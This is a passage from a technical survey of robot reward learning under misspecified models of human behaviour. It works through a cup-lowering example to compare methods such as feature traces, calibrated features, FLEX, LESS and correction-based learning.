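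Both sums are exactly the same. But the cup now starts with a jolt, almost stops halfway down, and hits the table at full speed, because it takes its large steps at the ends and its small ones in the middle, the reverse of the S-shaped descent. A feature that measures acceleration or jerk would distinguish the two motions.

### When a small error in the model of people matters

No model of people is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one pessimistic and one optimistic result about this. It measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ.

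The pessimistic theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible person who differs from the model as little as you like, for every reward and in every situation. Yet the program's squared error in that person's reward weights is more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues constructed this person by changing the model's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. They consider such a person unlikely to exist, since real people don't depart from a model only at the actions a robot happens to record.

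The optimistic theorem puts a limit on the average error:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between the person and the model.

Here the divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters. The number c measures how sharply the probability of an action curves as the weights change, and it must be positive for both the person and the model. The theorem also assumes that a single set of weights fits the data best.

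These conditions fail for someone who lowers a cup gradually whatever they have been told to care about. Their behaviour doesn't change with the weights, so there is no curvature, and no set of weights fits best. Even if the conditions held, the error in the cup example would be too large for the theorem to be useful. At β = 1, the divergence between a person who always shows the gradual descent and the table model is about 2.8, and c is at most 0.54. The theorem's upper bound on the squared error is then at least 10, but the squared error can't exceed 1 if the weight lies between 0 and 1.

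Hong and colleagues' experiments support the optimistic theorem for other kinds of error. They simulated people who underestimate chance or care too much about the near future, and the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as these biases weakened. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the assumed model more like these players, the estimate of the pad's location gradually improved. However, each of these tests had only one unknown number, so the program couldn't attribute a habit to the wrong feature the way it does with the cup.

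### What the Boltzmann model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which errors in the assumed model of human behaviour are harmless given unlimited data. They considered people who choose one action at a time in a world with finitely many situations and actions. A robot using the Boltzmann model infers a reward with the correct best behaviour if, in each situation, the person has some chance of taking every action and their most likely action is a best one. How often they take the other actions doesn't matter.

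Lowering a cup gradually breaks this condition if the person truly cares only about the sum of the cup's heights. When the cup is on the shelf, the best action is to drop it all the way, but the most likely action is to lower it by a few centimetres. If the program can represent every possible reward, it will learn one that makes people's most likely actions the best ones, and the robot will lower the cup gradually. That is the right result only if people want a gradual descent, and the demonstrations are the same whether or not they do. A program limited to three features may be unable to represent a reward that makes gradual lowering best.

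A robot may also need to rank motions that aren't the best, for example when an obstacle blocks its first choice. Skalse and Abate showed that the Boltzmann model reliably gives the right full ranking only if nothing but its value of β is wrong. If a program instead assumes that people are perfectly optimal, any error in that assumption can lead it to a wrong reward, even if only the best behaviour matters. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises their work as showing that a wrong model of behaviour almost always produces a wrong reward. This is too strong for a robot that needs only the best motion, since the Boltzmann model can be wrong in many ways and still identify that motion.

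The earlier paper considers only whether two rewards agree. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how far apart two rewards are, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all behaviours in the same order. They found that an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can lead to an error close to 1 in the inferred reward. This holds for every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model.

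The cup example suggests how such a result is possible. At β = 0.01, a person who wants the cup low shows the abrupt drop 34.2% of the time and the late drop 32.4% of the time. For a person who wants it high, the figures are reversed. Each drop's frequency therefore differs by less than two percentage points between people who want opposite things, so a tiny error in the observed frequencies could make one person look like the other.

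Skalse and Abate also criticise the assumptions behind Hong and colleagues' optimistic theorem. In most real problems many rewards fit the data equally well, and nobody has shown when the curvature condition holds. They add that a small difference in weights can reverse the ranking of behaviours, and a large one can leave it unchanged.

Their theorems describe worst cases over a very wide range of rewards, and they acknowledge that a narrower range might avoid some of these cases. The cup study allowed only 19 sets of weights, so an arbitrarily small change couldn't produce a large error in the same way. The two groups' results are compatible. Small errors are often harmless, but there is no general guarantee that they will be. For the cup, the shared habit is a large error, and its effect depends mostly on which features and alternative motions the program has.

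### Two explanations for low confidence

When confidence is low under every set of weights, either the formula or the model of people may be wrong. Suppose people care about the table cost C and also about a smoothness cost S that is missing from the robot's list. With weight w on smoothness, they choose motions with probability

P(x) ∝ exp(−β [C(x) + w S(x)]).

Now suppose that they care only about the table, but habit makes some motions more likely than others, by a factor q(x):

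P(x) ∝ exp(−β C(x)) · q(x).

If q(x) = exp(−βw S(x)), the two formulas give every motion the same probability. With β = 1, w = 20 and squared steps as the smoothness cost, people choose the gradual descent from the three motions 98% of the time under both formulas. A program that has only the table feature infers almost no confidence, whichever formula is true. It could not determine which one is true from any number of demonstrations of this task.

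The robot should still act differently in the two cases. If people care about smoothness, the gradual descent is the best of the three motions for them. If they are only following a habit, the abrupt drop would serve them better.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proved a similar result for comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks one. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one option over the other are

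η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in reward, β is how much attention the person pays to that difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a preference for the familiar. Both β and η can vary from one comparison to the next. Xing showed that any reward whatsoever can then explain any pattern of choices, given suitable defaults.

Suppose 90% of people pick the gradual descent over the abrupt drop, which means log-odds of 2.2. They may care about efficiency, with β = 6.8 and no default, or about the table, with β = 1 and a default of 4.9 in favour of the gradual descent. Both explanations predict the same 90%.

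Xing also distinguishes options that are hard to compare because they are about equally good from options that differ in a way people fail to notice. In both cases, people choose each option about half the time. Someone who hasn't thought about the mug slipping might see little reason to prefer an early descent over a late one, or the reverse, even though the difference would matter to them if they knew about it.

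Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B, B is better than C, and most people choose the better option in every pair. But they notice the difference between B and C much more readily than the other two differences. The standard model for comparisons, the Boltzmann model applied to two options at a time, then ranks B above A.

According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a program can't learn both a reward and a model of behaviour from a single set of data just by favouring the simplest combination of the two.

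An engineer who sees low confidence in the table task therefore can't use β to decide what to repair. Adding a smoothness term is right if people want a smooth descent. But if they couldn't lower the arm any faster, the term would make the robot copy that limitation and keep the cup high for longer than they would like.

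## Methods that narrow the gap

When a robot has low confidence in the table task, its designers can change the formula, the model of people, or what they ask people to do. They can add smoothness terms, use motion priors or give demonstrators longer practice, but most of the methods below collect a different kind of information from people. Several of the studies use the same arm and similar household tasks, which makes them easy to compare. Bobu is an author of most of the studies, so the evidence comes largely from one group of researchers.

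### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) let a person teach the robot a feature missing from its list. The person guides the arm from a position where the feature is high to one where it is low, and the computer records the movement as a "feature trace". To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person starts with the robot's hand above the laptop and moves the hand away until the distance feels comfortable.

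The program uses only the order of the positions. For any two positions in a trace, the earlier one should have the higher feature value. A trace with 31 positions, the average length in the experiments, therefore gives 465 ordered pairs. A small neural network φ takes in a position s and outputs a number, and training adjusts it so that

exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′))

is close to 1 whenever s came before s′. Additional pairs encourage all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. The program then adds the feature to the robot's list and learns its weight from a correction or a demonstration.

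In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) tested six features on the JACO arm. They compared each learned feature with the formula the teacher had in mind, at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. The table and laptop features needed only four traces each, but a more complicated feature that penalised passing between two objects needed more. Twelve non-experts then taught three features, including the table feature, with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse, which some found frustrating. Their features were still much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's, though all twelve had technical backgrounds.

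Lowering the cup gradually gives a perfect trace of height, because every position is lower than the one before and the program ignores speed. So this movement is good evidence when the person gives it as a trace, even though it looks clumsy as a demonstration.

The robot still lowers the cup abruptly, though, because the network gives each position its own number and the robot adds these numbers up over time. As long as the number rises with height, the abrupt drop remains the best motion, however accurately the network has learned the feature.

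The experiments couldn't have revealed this problem. In one test, the true reward depended only on the table feature. The researchers had TrajOpt plan motions between 100 pairs of start and goal positions under the learned reward, then scored these motions with the true formula. A robot that dropped the cup to the table at once would have received the highest score. In this test, ten traces and one demonstration did no better than a neural network trained on ten demonstrations alone. Traces had a clear advantage only when the reward combined two or three features, and that advantage was no longer reliable when all the features came from the non-experts' simulated traces. That last comparison somewhat favored the network, which had learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

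In principle, people could teach a feature for suddenness in the same way. The network would need speeds as input, and the person would have to guide the arm from fast to slow movement. Bobu and colleagues expect people to find it harder to give informative traces for a feature such as slowing down near objects than for one based on distance.

The person would also have to know what to teach. In this method, the robot requests traces when its confidence falls below a chosen threshold. If a gradual descent lowers its confidence even though the table feature is already on its list, the robot will ask for a missing feature, and the person may not know which one it lacks.

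### Reshaping a feature to fit the situation

How urgently a robot needs to lower a cup may depend on what is in it. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) presents a method that learns how the situation changes the importance of features the robot already has. A person compares two states of the robot and its surroundings and picks the one that better respects a named feature, or says they are equal. For instance, if the stove is off, any two distances from it are equally good. A neural network takes in the original feature value and the full state, and learns to output a "calibrated" value that agrees with these answers.

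In one simulated task, which resembles the cup problem, a robot carries a block of varying weight, and simulated people want heavier blocks closer to the table. The calibrated height feature was nearly flat when there was no weight and steep when the weight was large.

After calibrating the features, the researchers learned their weights by asking simulated people which of two states they preferred overall. Their method reached a given accuracy with about a tenth as many of these questions as methods that learn from many tasks together. With five to ten questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. The question counts exclude the 100 to 300 questions used earlier to prepare the features, but the competing methods had the same number of preparatory questions.

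Twelve people also tried the method in person, answering 100 questions about how far a utensil should stay from a person and 100 about its distance from a stove. They rated the calibrated features above the original ones after as few as 25 answers, and ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 answers. Six people had roughly the same preference about distance from a person, while the other six described five different variations. The study didn't include the table feature, but this variety suggests that people may also disagree about how low to carry a cup.

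Calibration can change the cup's descent if the formula also penalises speed. In the earlier example, the formula adds up the height times a weight, plus half the squared speed, at each of the ten time steps. A weight of 0.048 brings the cup down in five steps. If an empty mug made the height feature a quarter as steep, the effective weight would be 0.012, and the cup would take all ten steps.

Without a speed penalty, calibration has much less effect. If people say that all heights below 20 centimetres are equally safe, the best motion still falls 40 centimetres in the first step. The questions can't reveal that people dislike this drop, because each one compares two still moments. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also measured accuracy on pairs of states, so their results don't show how well a robot would time a whole motion.

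### Describing the fault in words

A person who dislikes the abrupt drop could just tell the robot not to lower the cup so suddenly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a program that edits a robot's list of features in response to typed corrections. It uses a language model, GPT-4o, for three operations:

1. Add: the model judges whether the existing features cover the correction. If not, it names a new feature and writes the code that computes it.
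2. Generalise: the model works out the broader intention behind the correction and widens features to match. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop" can then apply to a phone as well.
3. Mask: the model removes features that don't matter to the task.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations, using the Boltzmann model.

In seven simulated navigation problems, FLEX scored between 91% and 100%, where 0% is the reward for the worst route and 100% is the reward for the best. The alternatives could only add features, could only remove them from a long list, or had the language model rewrite the list all at once. Each did well on some problems, but their lowest scores were between 43% and 64%. FLEX also performed better over five successive corrections to a simulated arm, while the other methods accumulated irrelevant features.

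In one study, twelve participants watched the simulated robot's current motion next to a goal motion and typed corrections to bring the robot's motion closer to the goal. They rated FLEX significantly above the add-only method for task performance, understanding of their intentions and avoidance of unintended consequences. But the goal motion was the optimum of a preset reward. If that reward had been a sum of heights, participants would have had to correct the robot toward an abrupt drop, even if they preferred a different motion.

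If the program has access to the cup's speed, the language model could still use a person's words to add a speed or jerk penalty, which traces of position can't provide. The penalty would connect each waypoint with the next. This could be enough for the person in the earlier calculation who trades jerk against height. Their demonstration is the best motion under a formula with both terms, so the robot could recover the weights from it.

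It might not be enough if the robot already has such a term with too small a weight, because the language model would then judge the list sufficient and add nothing. FLEX uses corrections only to decide which features matter, so it ignores the "even further" in "Stay even further away from the laptop", and would probably ignore "more slowly" too. The weights would depend on the demonstration, and a perfectly even descent suggests that the person cares only about squared speed and not about height. The researchers designed FLEX for slow handling of rigid objects, and caution that people may need more than language to specify features for fast-moving tasks.

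### Grouping similar motions

All of these methods keep the Boltzmann model, in which every alternative motion counts separately. In *LESS is More*, Bobu and colleagues replace it with a model that gives less weight to motions with many close neighbours. They adapted a rule from economics in which a person first chooses between distinct kinds of option and then picks one of that kind. For trajectories, the probability becomes

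P(x) ∝ exp(−β C(x)) / D(x), where D(x) = Σᵧ s(x, y).

Here s(x, y) is a similarity score that is highest when trajectories x and y have the same feature totals and falls towards zero as the difference between the totals grows. Ten trajectories with identical features therefore share the probability that one of them would have had alone.

In the experiment with routes around an obstacle, this model, called LESS, predicted that 47.5% of people would go left, and 41% did. LESS's prediction was closer than the Boltzmann model's, and with only 37 people the remaining difference could easily be chance.

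Bobu and colleagues simulated people with known preferences to test whether LESS or the Boltzmann model leads to better inferences about rewards. Each model did better when the simulated people chose according to it. LESS is therefore an improvement only if real people group similar motions as it assumes.

The researchers then applied both models to the human demonstrations on the robot arm. They couldn't know the true preferences there, so they measured how much the result changed when they drew a different sample of alternative trajectories. For single laptop demonstrations, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but not with 300 or 1,000. It was also more consistent overall for single table demonstrations. In the earlier example with two samples of 100, LESS found the same most probable weights as the Boltzmann model, but its certainty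 varied less.

When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the result reversed and LESS became less consistent than the Boltzmann model. They think this happened because a few unusual demonstrations strongly influence the Boltzmann model, which makes its answer consistent but not necessarily right. They say it is unclear which model is more accurate with pooled data.

LESS may make it harder to recognise that people care about the table. In the example with the abrupt drop, the gradual descent and ten nearly identical late drops, the Boltzmann model treats the gradual descent as mild evidence that the person cares about the table, because so many of the alternatives are higher. LESS counts the ten late drops as one, so the table explanation again fits no better than random choice.

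Grouping gradual descents together has a similar effect. Suppose the set contains ten nearly identical gradual descents, one abrupt drop and one late drop. Under the Boltzmann model, the efficiency explanation can make each gradual descent at most 1.2 times as likely as random choice would. Under LESS the limit is 3 times, so the program assigns a higher probability to the person wanting efficiency. LESS corrects for having many similar alternatives in the set, but it does not account for habits that everyone shares.

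### Correcting the robot's own motion

A person who can't produce the best motion may still be able to improve on the robot's. When someone pushes the arm during a task, the program works out how the push would bend the rest of the planned trajectory, then compares the features of the two versions. With weights written as penalties, Bobu and colleagues give the update as

θ′ = θ − α (Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)),

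where α sets the size of the change. If the push reduces a feature's total, that feature's weight rises.

Suppose the robot starts with weight 1 on the sum of heights and 0 on the sum of squared steps, so it plans the abrupt drop. The person holds the cup back so that it comes down through 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 metres. This raises the sum of heights from 0.6 to 1.2 and lowers the sum of squared steps from 0.36 to 0.12. With α = 0.5, the new weights are 0.7 and 0.12, and the robot still plans the abrupt drop. After three such corrections, the weights are 0.1 and 0.36, and the robot plans to come down in three steps, through 0.26 and 0.06 metres, even though the person has never shown it an ideal descent.

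Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2015) built their method around this advantage in *Learning preferences for manipulation tasks from online coactive feedback*. The person only has to suggest a trajectory somewhat better than the robot's. Some of the method's features also record how the motion changes over time, which a sum of heights can't do.

Bobu and colleagues' own implementation changes only the weight of the feature that the push affects most, because earlier research found that people more easily correct one feature at a time. In the cup example, that feature is the sum of heights, at least when distances are measured in metres. Three corrections would then reduce its weight from 1 to 0.1 but leave the weight on squared steps at zero, so the robot would still plan the abrupt drop.

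A robot also needs to recognise pushes that have nothing to do with its features. In the 2020 study that includes the cup demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues give the example of a person who pushes the arm towards the table when the robot has no table feature. An ordinary learning program would change the weights of whatever features it does have. Theirs estimates its confidence by comparing the person's push a with the smallest push a* that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

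β ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²).

Suppose someone pushes with a strength of 10. If 9.9 would have been enough, the difference between the squares of the two strengths is about 2. If 6 would have been enough, the difference is 64, and confidence is about 32 times lower. In the second case, much of the effort went into something the robot's features don't measure, so the robot should learn little from the push.

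Bobu and colleagues tested the method with people correcting a seven-jointed robot arm. They call their results promising, but note that they studied only motion planning with a small set of possible objectives. They also expect detection to get harder as robots consider more objectives, because one of those objectives may explain a push reasonably well by chance.

This check would catch the missing table feature but probably not the abrupt drop. When the robot lowers the cup abruptly and the person pushes straight up against it, the push changes the table feature very efficiently, so the robot's confidence is high. It concludes that the person wants the cup farther from the table, when the person may only have wanted it to come down more slowly.

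### When people step in

A robot can also learn from when a person intervenes. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a seven-jointed robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The method turns each correction into many small comparisons. It assumes that the robot's behaviour got a little worse at every time step until the person stopped it, and that the corrected motion after the intervention is better than the planned one at each of 30 matching points.

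Two neural networks learn from these comparisons, one from the motion before the intervention and one from the motion after it. Their inputs include how well the motion aligns with a possible goal, how consistent it is and how much progress it has made. The method does not require the correction to be the best possible motion.

Wang tested how well the networks could identify the person's goal and predict the next intervention. Comparing the two trajectories at matching points identified goals much better than comparing the whole trajectories once, with a KL divergence from the correct answer of 0.07 rather than 0.70. The motion before the intervention was more useful for prediction. In the runs used to choose settings, the average error in predicting the time left until an intervention was about 0.9 seconds with this motion, compared with 1.2 seconds with the matching points. The two networks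 together did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections the program had never seen.

The study didn't use what the networks learned to change the robot's motion, so it is uncertain how much this would help with the cup. The timing of an intervention should help if a person stops the robot because of how it moves, but an abrupt drop may be over before anyone can react. If the person intervenes while the cup is already gliding above the table, the program would treat the glide as getting steadily worse and could learn to avoid the one part of the motion that followed the instruction.

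### Asking about one feature

A robot can also direct people's attention to whatever their demonstrations left unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* describes a method that finds features that vary a lot between demonstrations. If someone always kept a similar distance from a laptop, they were probably paying attention to it. If the distance varied widely, they may not care about it, or they may have been concentrating on something else.

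To decide how much variation is too much, the researchers simulate people who attend to different combinations of features, and record how much each feature varies when people attend to it and when they ignore it. The program compares the real demonstrations with these records, and a language model helps exclude features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

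The program gives each feature its own β when it learns the weights. In the new demonstrations, β is high for the feature the robot asked about and low for the others. So if a person tilts the cup while concentrating on the laptop, the robot doesn't learn that tilting is fine.

In simulation, the robot recovered the reward faster this way than by asking about random features. The table feature was a partial exception. The learned reward was good from the start even when simulated people ignored that feature, perhaps because motions that did well on the other three also tended to stay low.

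The researchers also asked twelve people to guide a real arm under three conditions, in which the robot named a feature, showed its current motion, or asked for a demonstration without guidance. The learned reward improved only when the robot named the feature, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It got worse by 0.016 when the robot showed its motion and by 0.018 when it gave no guidance. Most of this benefit depended on the separate values of β, and the differences were no longer significant when the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions. People didn't find any of the conditions significantly less work. Five preferred the named feature, five preferred seeing the robot's motion, and two preferred no guidance.

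Naming a feature didn't always make the robot's request clear. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people showed it a safe working distance, which brought the arm closer than before, while others moved the arm as far away as they could. A request about height above the table could be just as ambiguous. Some people showed a sensible way to come down, and others moved the arm down as fast as possible.

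The robot might never make that request, because a shared habit produces little variation. If some people lower the cup evenly in nine steps and others in ten, their sums of heights are 3.0 and 3.3, a difference of 0.3, while the sums for the abrupt and late drops differ by 5.4. The program would probably infer that everyone had paid close attention to the table, even if they were just moving out of habit.

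If the robot did ask, another gradual descent could mislead it. Suppose the three original motions are the only options, with β = 1 for the table and 0 for efficiency. The gradual descent then has a probability of 0.06 if the person cares about the table and 0.33 if they don't. After the request, the program assumes the person was concentrating on the table, so the same motion becomes stronger evidence that the table doesn't matter.

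### Which fault each method repairs

Most of these methods change one part of the learning process and take the rest as given, which limits how much they help in the cup example.

| Method | What people provide | What it changes | Likely effect on the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | Movements from high to low values of a feature | Formula | The table feature improves, but the abrupt drop stays best |
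| Calibrated features | Comparisons of two states | Formula | The descent slows in some situations, if speed also has a cost |
| FLEX | Typed corrections and demonstrations | Formula | A speed or jerk term can be added, but words don't set its weight |
| LESS | Ordinary demonstrations | Model of people | Similar motions count less, but a shared habit still misleads |
| Corrections with a confidence estimate | Pushes during the motion | Input and model of people | A missing table feature shows up, but a push against the drop looks like dislike of the table |
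| Timing of corrections | Interventions | Input | Unknown, and an abrupt drop may be too quick to interrupt |
| Targeted requests | Extra demonstrations focused on one feature | Input and model of people | The robot may not ask, because the habit looks like attention |

Having people compare whole motions could correct more than one fault, if the robot also has a feature that measures change. Suppose people watch a robot arm descend at a steady speed in four, six and eight steps, and prefer the six-step descent. They didn't have to steer the arm, so their preference can't be due to difficulty controlling it.

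With the table feature alone, no weight fits both preferences. Choosing six steps over four suggests that people want the cup higher, but choosing six over eight suggests that they want it lower. The designer can infer from this contradiction that the formula is missing something, but can't infer that from a single gradual demonstration.

Adding the sum of squared steps to the formula resolves the problem. The descents in four, six and eight steps have height totals of 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7, and sums of squared steps of 0.09, 0.06 and 0.045. If people prefer six steps to four, the ratio of their weight on height to their weight on squared steps must be less than 0.05. If they also prefer six to eight, it must be more than 0.025. A robot that plans with a ratio in this range brings the cup down in 7 to 10 steps. Its first step is still 12 to 16 centimetres, because the formula has no penalty on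 acceleration, and people would have to see that motion too before anyone could say whether they accept it.
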